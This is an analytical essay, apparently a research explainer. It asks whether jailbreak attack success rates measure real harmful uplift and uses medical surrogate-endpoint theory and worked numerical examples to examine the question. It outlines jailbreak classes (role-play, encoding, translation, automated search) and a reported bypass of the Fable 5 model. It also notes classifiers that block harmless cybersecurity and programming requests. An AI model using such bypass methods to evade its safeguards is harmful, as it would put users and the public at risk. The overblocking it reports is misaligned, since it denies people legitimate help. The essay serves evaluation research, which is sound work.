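# Is jailbreak success a valid surrogate for real-world harmful uplift?

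## Refusals, jailbreaks and uplift

A jailbreak is an input designed to make an AI language model answer a request that its safeguards should refuse. Developers, academics and government institutes test models by trying jailbreaks and measuring the share that work, called the attack success rate. This rate informs decisions about releasing and regulating models. The harm those decisions aim to prevent depends instead on uplift, which is how much more a person can accomplish with the model than with whatever else is available. Uplift can be low even when most jailbreaks work, because the model may offer an attacker nothing new, and it can be high for the one person who succeeds when almost all jailbreaks fail.

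### Refusal and the ways around it

A language model that has only learned to predict text will try to continue almost any request, including a request for help with a crime. Developers therefore train it further to decline certain requests, and a reply that does so is called a refusal. Many also add filters, often smaller AI systems called classifiers, that check the request or the answer and block it if it looks dangerous. Refusal training, filters and account controls are all safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), about the protections on one of the company's Claude models, describes combining several safeguards because none is perfect alone.

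Classifiers let some dangerous requests through and block some harmless ones, and reducing one error usually increases the other. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose to block a wide range of cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". A user can therefore get past the filter and get help with nothing more dangerous than routine defensive work. This still counts as a bypass, which occurs whenever a model or its filters fail to refuse or block a request, whatever the quality of the answer.

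Evaluators use a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training or filters, to measure a model's capabilities separately from its refusals. A failed jailbreak reveals little about those capabilities. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists access to versions that need no jailbreaking among the best practices for expert testers.

Jailbreaks come in many kinds. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test suite from an industry consortium, use a taxonomy with seventeen mechanisms for single-message attacks alone. Four broad classes are enough to follow most of the literature:

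- Role-play attacks place the request inside a story or a character, so that answering seems to fit the part.
- Encoding attacks write the request in a cipher or another altered form.
- Translation attacks put the request into a language with little written material for models to learn from.
- Automated search uses software, often a second language model, to revise the wording until something works.

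Practical attacks often mix these techniques, as the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes. Attacks can also fail for reasons unrelated to safety. Encoding attacks did poorly in the MLCommons tests, and Maple and colleagues suspect that some models could not read the disguised request.

### What counts as a success

An automated jailbreak test has three roles. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) calls them the target, the attacker and the judge. The target is the model under test, and the attacker writes the prompts. The judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, decides whether an answer counts as a successful jailbreak. The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts or requests. The choice of denominator affects the rate. Panfilov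 and colleagues allowed up to 25 attempts per request and counted the request as broken if any attempt worked.

The scoring rule matters at least as much. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce published success rates, and one reason they give is that studies use three different thresholds for success. Some count any answer that does not explicitly refuse, some require a substantive attempt to respond, and some require an answer that fulfils the harmful purpose. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), sending unchanged requests several times gave an apparent success rate of 100% when answers were checked only for refusal phrases, and 50% when a language model graded them. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judging methods built on the same underlying model and found that they differed substantially in how well they matched human labels.

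The MLCommons benchmark goes further than most towards measuring help. Its judge gives each answer an "enablement" score from 0 to 2, with 2 for specific, usable information that materially increases the user's ability to do the harmful thing. But the judge scores only the text, and no user takes part, so this is not a direct measure of uplift. In nine of the eleven hazard categories, an answer can also count as a violation with no enablement if it endorses or excuses the behaviour. Compared with human labels, the judge flagged 37.9% of the safe answers as violations and missed 16.4% of the actual violations.

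### Uplift as a difference

Uplift is the gain in what a person can accomplish with the model over what the same person could accomplish with other available resources. For a task with a clear pass or fail, it is a subtraction:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the best alternative)

When measuring uplift, the person, the task and the time allowed must be the same with the model as with the best alternative. Suppose 100 beginners have two days to set up a working mail server. If 30 would succeed with web search and 45 with the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Among 100 professional administrators, 95 might succeed with web search and 96 with the model, an uplift of one point. If 42 of the beginners would have succeeded with an older, free model, that model becomes the best alternative, and the new model's uplift for beginners drops to three points even though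 the new model hasn't changed.

A beginner can do a task for the first time only once, so researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare the groups. These experiments are called human uplift studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a standard form for reporting the result, which states the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its uncertainty, the comparison condition and the period. A standard form would help because, as the paper shows, organisations use "uplift" differently. The research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, ties uplift studies to what bad actors could do. OpenAI has used the word for improvement from one model version to the next, which doesn't involve human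 performance.

A novice, someone with little or no training in the field, may gain from an explanation that any specialist already knows. An expert gains only if the model saves time or provides information the expert lacks. Developers' safety policies differ on which of these groups they cover. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compares the policies of twelve developers. OpenAI's refers to novices with "a basic relevant technical background", Microsoft's refers to experts with doctorates, and some others describe no particular actor. A claim that a model "provides uplift", without specifying to whom, is hard to check against policies that define the actor so loosely.

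Unreliable answers may also help an expert but be of no use to a novice. Anthropic's draft scale for grading the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks gives a lower score for "capability gain" when only some of the outputs work and it takes expertise to tell which ones, because the attacker still has to supply the judgment the model was supposed to replace.

**Web search and other models.** Evaluations of chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks usually compare the model with internet search, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. To measure the added risk of a particular release, it is more natural to compare the model with other available models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what people can already get cheaply and easily, and notes that most evaluations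 still do not systematically test against such baselines.

A jailbreak's severity can depend on which other tools it is compared with. Anthropic's draft scale gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. A jailbreak that does the same today scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

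A serious objection to letting the baseline move like this is that small increases add up. If ten releases in a row each add three points over the one before, the last is thirty points above web search, even though no single release looked alarming. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* calls this a "slippery slope", and says it is worse when developers publish a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. Both comparisons are legitimate, since uplift over web search bears on how dangerous AI has become, and uplift over other models bears on how much this release adds.

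Some researchers try to estimate how much harm language models add. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses base rates and past cases to estimate the risk in a scenario without language models, then estimates how much their use adds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) takes a similar approach, using benchmark scores as a proxy for capability. It concludes that there is enough public data to calibrate a risk model for cyberattacks, but too little evidence on biology to set a quantitative threshold.

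### From bypass to harm

Several things have to be true before a bypass leads to harm that the model made possible:

1. The model answers the request.
2. The answer is correct and complete.
3. The user recognises it as a good answer and understands it.
4. The user could not have got the same help elsewhere.
5. The user is able to carry it out.
6. The user has the materials and the intent.

An attack success rate measures whether a model answers and, with a strict judge, to some extent whether the answer is correct. This leaves out a lot, as a harmless example shows. Suppose a university sets up a tutoring model to refuse complete protocols for assessed laboratory exercises. A first-year chemistry student gets round this with a role-play prompt, and the model writes out how to make one litre of a 0.1 molar solution of table salt. The protocol is fluent, well ordered and names the right glassware,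 but it tells the student to weigh out 58.4 grams of salt instead of 5.84 grams.

Suppose a jailbroken model gives a student a protocol for preparing a solution, but a misplaced decimal point makes the solution ten times too strong and the student fails the exercise. A judge that checks for refusals would record a success, and a judge that grades how specific and convincing the answer is would very likely do the same. A lecturer would have spotted the error at once but would not need the protocol. Even the correct amount would have helped the student little, since introductory textbooks explain the calculation, and a student without a balance could not have used the answer at all.

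The probability of harm that the model made possible is the probability of a bypass multiplied by the probability of each further condition, given the ones before it. If a new jailbreak raises the bypass rate from 40% to 80% and changes nothing else, the probability of harm doubles. If it also halves the share of answers that are correct, the probability of harm stays the same. Jailbreak success is therefore a good guide to uplift only to the extent that the probabilities of the later conditions stay constant, or move in the same direction, when the success rate changes.

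The length of the list does not by itself mean that success is unlikely, though, because the conditions are not independent and a failure need not be final. The student could ask the model to check its arithmetic, or notice an odd result and start again. A model that corrects its own mistakes and talks a beginner through the practical work improves the odds of meeting several conditions at once.

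Much of the list also concerns the user, whom jailbreak benchmarks barely represent. In the MLCommons benchmark, the adversary sends one message and reads the reply. Zhang proposes that, before testing, evaluators specify six attributes of the person or group they are worried about: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These attributes matter because a funded team with a laboratory and a year to work may get substantial help from an answer that is useless to an amateur working alone for a weekend.

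### Why tests stop at the bypass

Running a jailbreak benchmark takes prompts, a judge and computing time. Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target with language models in every role, and a developer can repeat such a test whenever a model changes. Uplift studies need human participants, usually many of them and for a long time. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that researchers cannot recruit terrorists and so have to guess which of their characteristics matter. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners, who said that models change quickly and participants' familiarity with AI keeps shifting. These changes can make even a careful trial out of date by the time it is published.

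The most direct experiment would let participants complete a real attack, which would be unethical, so trials have to use harmless substitute tasks or stop at planning. Waiting for real events doesn't solve the problem, because the worst ones are rare and a handful of cases cannot show which safeguard works. In 2025, Panfilov and colleagues still described the real-world harm from jailbroken models as rather limited.

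Jailbreak success has become what medicine calls a surrogate endpoint, a measure used in place of the outcome of interest (the true endpoint) because it is quicker, cheaper or safer to observe. A trial that gives participants a helpful-only model instead assumes the safeguards have been bypassed and studies what people can then do. Neither kind of study alone measures both the chance of a bypass and the uplift that follows.

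### False alarm and false reassurance

Jailbreak success can suggest harmful uplift where there is little. Fable 5 is a plausible example. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, and Amazon researchers then bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. In Anthropic's later tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write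 the same demonstration.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, after users had been without access for more than two weeks. A new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

Most of this account comes from the company whose products were off the market. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also says that the capabilities in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge, but that officials feared the jailbreaks that might come next. A comparison with weaker models does not address that fear, because a minor bypass may be a sign that a serious one is within reach. Barton-Cooper, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, objects that developers rate the severity of jailbreaks themselves, with opaque criteria and an incentive to play the findings down. Outsiders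 should be able to check conclusions such as "no uplift over other models".

The opposite error is false reassurance, where a model's attack success rate is low but real uplift is still available. This can happen because testers score models one at a time, while attackers can choose among them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the same attacks on four frontier models yielded hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest and none against the two strongest. That result is reassuring about the two strongest models, but an attacker would use the others. A single model's average success rate can mislead in the same way if most attacks fail but one works every time.

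A jailbreak success rate can also stay the same while the potential harm grows. For example, 5% of attacks might succeed against each of two generations of a model, but the older one might produce vague summaries and the newer one expert advice. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* makes this point about DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with published weights, arguing that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if a model remains vulnerable to jailbreaks. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) warns against assuming that jailbreaks make the strongest models' answers worse.

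Anyone who downloads a model with published weights can train it to stop refusing, and then needs no jailbreak. The model's attack success rate is therefore a poor measure of how much help a determined user will get from it. If the uplift turns out to be larger than the tests suggested, the developer cannot recall the copies already downloaded.

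## How medicine tests a surrogate endpoint

People who survive a heart attack often have extra, early beats in the lower chambers of the heart, and those with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats, and they expected the drugs to reduce deaths. Hundreds of thousands of patients a year took them for that reason, according to DeMets, Psaty and Fleming in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then tested whether the drugs saved lives.

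Before randomising anyone, the investigators gave each patient a drug and used a portable recorder to check whether the extra beats had subsided. By March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this phase, and the drugs had worked in 1,727 of them (75%) (*Preliminary report*, 1989). Only these patients, in whom a drug had already succeeded on the surrogate, entered the main comparison, where they were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo.

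The investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients on them were dying. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
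| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

Drugs that suppressed irregular beats increased deaths from irregular heart rhythm. Nonfatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so a trial that counted only those would have missed the danger too. The investigators could not explain how the drugs caused the extra deaths.

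### Why surrogates fail

Surrogates are still common in medical research. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials use one as the main outcome, depending on the field and the definition. The paper counts a measure as a surrogate only if there is some scientific reason to expect it to predict how a treatment will benefit or harm patients.

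Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate end points in clinical trials*, explained the failures by tracing the causal paths between the treatment, the disease and the outcome. A surrogate may correlate with the outcome without being on the causal path to it. For example, heavy smoking can cause both stained fingers and lung cancer, but removing the stains would not lower the risk of cancer.

The disease may also cause the outcome through several paths. If a treatment acts only on the path that runs through the surrogate, the surrogate improves while the disease keeps doing damage through the others. A treatment may also help through a path that the surrogate does not capture, in which case the surrogate understates the benefit. The later article on intermediate outcomes, which DeMets also co-wrote, suggests that this may happen in trials of checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that help the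 immune system attack tumours. These drugs can have important long-term effects that short-term measures of tumour size may miss.

Finally, the treatment may have effects unrelated to the disease, such as poisoning another organ. No measure of the disease will detect those effects.

A surrogate can perform badly even when it seems like an obvious step toward the outcome. For example, nonfatal heart attacks have failed to reach an acceptable standard as a surrogate for death, according to *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022), a review of the statistical methods and their use by regulators.

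### Why correlation between individuals is not enough

Patients who had more extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and doctors treated the extra beats because of that correlation. But the correlation was across different patients, and doctors needed to know what would happen to a given patient after a drug removed the extra beats.

Cancer research provides a clearer case because there are many trials to compare. Patients whose tumours shrink under treatment live longer than those whose tumours do not. DeMets and colleagues discuss an analysis of 24 randomised trials of checkpoint inhibitors that tested whether the drugs with larger effects on tumour shrinkage also had larger effects on survival. The correlation was 0.57 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.89). For another popular surrogate, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, the correlation with the effect on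 survival was 0.42 (0.04 to 0.81). These data are compatible with anything from almost no relationship to a strong one.

An invented example shows how one kind of correlation can exist without the other. In a group of 100 untreated patients, 20 have tumours that shrink unaided, and 16 of those 20 survive. Of the other 80, 40 survive, for a total of 56. In a similar group, a drug shrinks the tumours of 20 additional patients but has no effect on how long anyone lives. Those 20 come from the 80 of whom half survive, so about 10 of them survive. About 26 of the 40 patients with shrunken tumours now survive, as do about 30 of the 60 without, so the total is still 56. Shrinkage is correlated with survival in both groups because patients whose tumours shrink unaided are more likely to survive, but the drug doubles the number of patients with shrunken tumours without saving anyone.

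The same problem arises for machine-learning models that predict disease. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, consider a model that predicts heart failure from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Even if the model predicts accurately, researchers cannot assume that the change in predicted risk from before to after a treatment is the treatment's effect. The treatment must also change the risk through some mechanism that shows up in the recording, and researchers cannot check that from data that lack the treated patients' outcomes.

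### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, gave the first formal definition. A variable is a surrogate if a valid test of whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true endpoint. This standard is hard to meet, even though it concerns only whether there is an effect, not its size.

Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true endpoint. For outcomes that either happen or do not, the definition leads to four conditions that researchers can check in a trial:

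1. The treatment affects the true endpoint: P(T | Z) ≠ P(T).
2. The treatment affects the surrogate: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S).
3. The surrogate predicts the true endpoint: P(T | S) ≠ P(T).
4. Given the surrogate, the true endpoint does not depend on the treatment: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

Most of the difficulty lies in condition 4. It means that two patients with the same value of the surrogate have the same chance of the outcome, whichever treatment they received. The reason for requiring it comes from a simple identity, which Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, use to set out the argument:

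P(T | Z) = Σ P(T | S = s, Z) × P(S = s | Z), summed over every value s of the surrogate.

If condition 4 holds, the first factor on the right does not depend on the treatment, so the treatment can affect the outcome only through the second factor, the distribution of the surrogate. A treatment that does not change the surrogate therefore does not change the outcome. Inferring an effect on the outcome from an effect on the surrogate requires condition 3 and the assumption that the changes in the surrogate do not cancel out, with gains for some patients exactly balancing losses for others.

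Prentice considered breast cancer screening, where researchers wanted to use diagnoses of advanced cancer in place of deaths. Under Condition 4, the definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that women who don't meet it have almost no risk of dying from the disease. Otherwise, screening could save lives among them that a count of advanced cancers would miss. The definition must also be strict enough that women who do meet it face the same risk whether or not they were screened. Broadening it to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

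A surrogate is also valid only for the treatments being compared. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to be one for drugs that lower cholesterol. Researchers might use smoking histories to compare educational programmes meant to prevent lung cancer, but those histories would be useless for testing a pill that prevents lung cancer in people who keep smoking.

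MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015), in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, list several weaknesses of this test. Requiring the surrogate to capture the entire effect is probably unrealistic. The test can reject a bad surrogate but can't confirm a good one, because that would mean proving that a difference is exactly zero, and a small trial may miss a real difference. The conditions match Prentice's definition only for yes-or-no endpoints. They also ignore other factors that might influence both the surrogate and the outcome. Buyse (2011), in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, credits Prentice's definition with focusing attention on formal validation but thinks it may have made people too pessimistic about whether any measure could qualify.

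### The proportion explained

Freedman and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question with a matter of degree. They estimated the treatment's effect on the outcome twice, once as it stood and once after adjusting statistically for the surrogate:

proportion explained = 1 − (adjusted effect ÷ unadjusted effect)

If the effect disappears on adjustment, the surrogate explains all of it. If the effect does not change, the surrogate explains none.

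They applied this to a trial of cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol, in 3,806 middle-aged men followed for an average of 7.4 years. Heart attacks or deaths from heart disease occurred in 8.8% of the placebo group and 6.9% of the treated group. Adjusting for cholesterol levels at one year shrank the treatment effect in their statistical model from −0.261 to −0.131, so lower cholesterol seemed to explain half of the benefit. But the 95% confidence interval for that share ran from 7% to 591%, which they called too wide to be useful.

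A figure of 591% is possible because the quantity is not a true proportion and exceeds 100% whenever adjusting for the surrogate reverses the direction of the treatment effect. The interval is wide because the estimate divides one uncertain number by another, and the drug's effect was only about twice its standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's random error.

Larger effects would help only somewhat. Freedman and colleagues calculated what a study could show if the surrogate explained the entire effect. With an effect four times its standard error, and other conditions like those in the cholesterol trial, researchers would have a 92% chance of showing that the surrogate explains at least half of the effect, but only a 25% chance of showing that it explains at least three-quarters. Even an effect eight times its standard error, which few trials produce, would raise the latter chance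 only to 73%.

### Comparing effects across trials

A single trial provides one treatment effect on the surrogate and one on the true endpoint. The ratio of the second to the first is called the relative effect, but researchers cannot tell from one trial whether it will be the same for the next treatment. Buyse, Molenberghs and others therefore analyzed collections of trials.

Molenberghs (2022), in *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, sets out the pair of equations for one trial. With many trials, each has its own version, here for patient j in trial i:

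S = μ(S, i) + α(i) × Z + error

T = μ(T, i) + β(i) × Z + error

The μ terms are the average results without the treatment, α(i) is the treatment's effect on the surrogate in trial i, and β(i) is its effect on the true endpoint. Each trial becomes a point on a graph, with α along the bottom and β up the side. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in β that α accounts for. In its simplest form it is the squared correlation between the two:

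R²(trial) = [correlation of α(i) and β(i)]²

A value of 1 means that a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome exactly, and 0 means that it is no help in a linear prediction. The slope and intercept of the fitted line matter as well as how closely the points fit it. In one version of the method that Weir and Taylor describe, the line for a good surrogate must have a nonzero slope and pass through the origin, so that a treatment with no effect on the surrogate is predicted to have none on the outcome.

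Buyse distinguishes trial-level association, which measures whether changing the surrogate goes with changing the outcome, from individual-level association, the correlation between surrogate and outcome among patients. A good surrogate should have both. Estimating trial-level association takes many randomised trials that measured both endpoints. When there are too few, researchers can divide one large trial by country or hospital and treat each part as a small trial. But in an example from Molenberghs, 190 patients were spread over 36 centres, some with only two patients, and a treatment effect estimated from two people is mostly noise.

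The R² a surrogate needs is partly a matter of convention. Germany's institute for assessing treatments regards a surrogate as highly reliable if the lower end of the correlation's confidence interval is at least 0.85, which corresponds to an R² of 0.72. It was the only such agency Weir and Taylor found that discussed numerical cut-offs.

The surrogate threshold effect, which avoids such a cut-off, is the smallest effect on the surrogate that would let researchers predict, with the usual statistical confidence, some effect on the true endpoint. Suppose past trials show that each one-point fall in the surrogate predicts a half-point fall in the outcome, give or take 15 points for a new treatment. A 20-point fall in the surrogate then predicts a 10-point fall in the outcome, but the range runs from a 5-point rise to a 25-point fall, so the treatment might be useless or harmful. The threshold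 is 30 points, where the range just reaches zero, and any larger fall in the surrogate predicts a benefit. If the margin were 60 points instead of 15, the threshold would be 120 points, which no treatment could reach on a surrogate measured as a percentage. A surrogate whose threshold is out of reach cannot support a decision, even if its R² is respectable.

Both measures depend on which trials went into them. DeMets and colleagues warn that validation for one class of drug may not carry over to another class, or even to another drug in the same class. They accept cancer recurrence or death as a validated surrogate for one family of chemotherapy after colon cancer surgery, and blood pressure for drugs that lower it. But evidence about tumour shrinkage under chemotherapy does not establish whether it is a valid surrogate for checkpoint inhibitors, which work differently. Doctors can also apply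 conclusions about harm too broadly. The review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* objects that doctors extended the arrhythmia trial's warning from heart attack survivors to patients with quite different heart conditions, for whom there was no direct evidence.

Medicine often fails to meet these standards. Weir and Taylor rank the evidence for a surrogate in three levels, from weakest to strongest: biological plausibility, correlation between the surrogate and the outcome among patients, and randomised trials in which treatments that improved the surrogate also improved the outcome. They cite a review of 194 US cancer drug approvals based on surrogates between 1992 and 2019. For 61%, nobody had documented any correlation between the surrogate and survival, and only 5% had a consistently high correlation.

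Surrogates also tend to make treatments look better. In a comparison of 185 trials from leading medical journals, 62% of trials using surrogates reported a positive effect, against 37% of those using outcomes that matter directly to patients. The effects in the surrogate trials were on average 28% to 48% larger. Some of the gap may exist because surrogates are easier to change, which is a reason for using them. But a reader who takes the surrogate result as the benefit to patients will overestimate that benefit.

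### Patients whose surrogate does not change

Prentice's condition 4 requires comparing patients who ended up with the same value of the surrogate. Randomisation makes the treated and untreated groups alike at the start, but sorting patients by something that happened later can make the groups differ again. For example, patients whose tumours shrink only with a drug's help may be sicker than patients whose tumours shrink without it.

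Principal stratification, which the statisticians Frangakis and Rubin proposed in 2002, groups patients by what would happen to the surrogate under each treatment. If the surrogate is tumour shrinkage, there are four groups: patients whose tumours would shrink either way, only with the drug, only without it, or not at all. A patient's group does not depend on which treatment they are randomly assigned, so comparing treatments within a group is fair.

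The method then asks about patients whose surrogate the treatment would not change. For them, the treatment should make no difference to the true endpoint either:

P(T(1) | S(0) = S(1) = s) = P(T(0) | S(0) = S(1) = s)

S(1) and T(1) are the patient's results with the drug, and S(0) and T(0) are the results without it. If the drug saves or kills patients whose tumours it does not affect, it is affecting survival in some way other than through the tumour.

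The weakness is that researchers have to rely on assumptions, because each patient receives only one of the treatments and nobody can observe both S(0) and S(1). Buyse wrote in 2011 that the approach was elegant but had not yet led to convincing applications, though he expected causal methods to become important. Weir and Taylor describe later work that connects these methods with the comparisons across trials.

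### The surrogate paradox

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse. The arrhythmia drugs are the best-known case. Another is hormone therapy after menopause, which lowers cholesterol. People with low cholesterol have less heart disease, but in a randomised trial the therapy increased heart problems.

MacCormick and colleagues point out that neither Prentice's conditions nor the measures based on many trials rule out the paradox. They recommend asking three questions from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele: whether the treatment might harm patients by a route that bypasses the surrogate, whether some other factor might explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together, and whether the treatment might change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it. If the answer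 to all three is "probably not", the surrogate is safer to use. The answers are judgments based on background knowledge, and a "yes" doesn't prove that the surrogate is bad.

The last question is the least intuitive, but a language model filter can illustrate it. Suppose 800 novices and 200 experts want help with a harmful task. Novices succeed 10% of the time whether or not they get an answer from the model, because they cannot use it. Experts succeed 40% of the time without an answer and 80% with one. Under an old filter, 60% of each group get an answer. A new filter targets crude wording, so only 10% of novices get an answer, but 90% of experts do because they phrase their requests technically.

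| | Old filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| Users who get an answer | 600 | 260 |
| Novices who succeed | 80 | 80 |
| Experts who succeed | 128 | 152 |
| All users who succeed | 208 | 232 |

The new filter cuts bypasses by more than half. Under both filters, users who get an answer succeed more often than users who do not. Yet the new filter increases the number of successful users, because almost none of the requests it stops would have led to success.

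### Three questions about jailbreaks

In a test of a safeguard, users correspond to patients, the safeguard to the treatment, a bypass to the surrogate, and success at the harmful task to the true endpoint. Since the safeguard does not change what people can do without the model, any fall in success at the task is an equal fall in uplift. Each randomised comparison of two safeguards would give one α and one β, as a drug trial does.

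Researchers also use jailbreak success rates to compare attacks and to compare models, which are different "treatments". As Prentice pointed out for blood pressure, evidence that the surrogate works for one comparison does not show that it works for another.

Comparing safeguards, with the model and the attackers held fixed, tests whether reducing jailbreak success also reduces uplift. The easiest case is a safeguard that simply refuses more often. Other safeguards work partly in ways that a bypass rate doesn't measure. A model might answer a suspicious request vaguely, or a developer might close an account after several attempts, which prevents the follow-up questions that a novice needs. Such safeguards could reduce uplift a good deal without much changing the share of requests that get through.

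When attacks are compared on the same model with the same safeguards, a more successful attack may not give more uplift, because an attack can change the answers as well as their number. Suppose 10% of people succeed at a task without an answer from the model. One attack gets an answer 90% of the time, but only 12% of users with such an answer succeed. Overall success is 11.8%, an uplift of 1.8 points. Another attack works 40% of the time, and 25% of users with an answer succeed. Overall success is 16%, an uplift of six points. The second attack gives over three times the uplift with less than half the success rate. Researchers have measured how much jailbreaks degrade real answers, and the loss varies greatly between attacks.

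Comparing different models means judging whether the one that is easier to jailbreak adds more risk. This is like comparing different classes of drug, because almost everything can differ at once, including the knowledge the models contain, how well they correct a user's mistakes and whether anyone can download them. A user may learn nothing new from a weak model that answers every question. Even perfect evidence that stronger safeguards reduce uplift on one model would not show which of two models is more dangerous.

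All three comparisons also depend on what the judge counts as a successful jailbreak. As with "advanced" breast cancer, the definition can be too broad or too narrow. If the judge counts every non-refusal, a success under one safeguard may help the user far more than a success under another. If it counts only complete, expert answers, partial answers that help a skilled user will be recorded as failures.

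### A safeguard that refuses some requests and degrades the rest

Suppose 10% of people can complete a harmful task with the internet alone. Each person given access to a model makes one request. Without a safeguard, the model answers everyone, and 30% succeed. With a safeguard, 60% of requests get through, but the answers are worse, and only 15% of the people who receive them succeed. The model refuses the other 40%, who then use the internet alone, and 10% of them succeed.

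| | Internet only | Model, no safeguard | Model with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests answered | none | 100% | 60% |
| Success among people with an answer | none | 30% | 15% |
| Success among everyone else | 10% | none | 10% |
| Overall success | 10% | 30% | 13% |
| Uplift | 0 points | 20 points | 3 points |

Overall success with the safeguard is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 10% = 13%. The safeguard removes 17 of the 20 points of uplift, or 85%, but reduces the bypass rate by only 40%, from 100% to 60%.

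Someone who knew only the bypass rates would assume that answers were as useful as before and predict overall success of 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%, a fall of 8 points. The fall in bypasses therefore explains 8 of the 17 points, or about 47%. The other 9 points come from the worse answers that 60% of people received.

The 47% figure compares each refusal with the good answer the person would have had without the safeguard, which raises success from 10% to 30%. The formula of Freedman and colleagues gives a lower figure. Among people who get an answer, success is 30% without the safeguard and 15% with it, so adjusting for bypass reduces the effect from 17 points to 15, and 1 − 15/17 is about 12%. This calculation compares each refusal with the poor answer the safeguard would otherwise have allowed, which raises success only from 10% to 15%. When a safeguard changes both the number and the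 quality of answers, there is no single correct way to divide the effect between them, but bypass accounts for less than half of it on either calculation.

The example fails Prentice's condition 4 because people who received an answer have different chances of success depending on the safeguard. It also fails the principal stratification test if the people who get through are no more skilled than the rest. For the 60% who get through, the safeguard halves the chance of success without changing whether the model answers.

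Three variations show how this could affect a comparison of safeguards. All start from the same unprotected model, which gives 20 points of uplift.

| Safeguard | Requests answered | Success after an answer | Overall success | Remaining uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses some, degrades the rest | 60% | 15% | 13% | 3 points |
| Refuses some | 60% | 30% | 22% | 12 points |
| Refuses most | 30% | 30% | 16% | 6 points |
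| Refuses none, degrades all | 100% | 15% | 15% | 5 points |

The first two safeguards have the same bypass rate, but one leaves four times as much uplift as the other. The last safeguard would look worthless in a jailbreak benchmark that counted refusals, but it leaves less uplift than the safeguard that refuses 70% of requests. If we treat the four rows as trials, the trial-level R² between the fall in bypass rate and the fall in uplift is about 0.02.

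For the two safeguards that only refuse, uplift falls by exactly two points for every ten-point drop in the bypass rate. A developer who had validated the surrogate on such safeguards would have good reason to trust it, but would then misjudge the first safeguard that changed the model's answers.

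## What attack success rates measure

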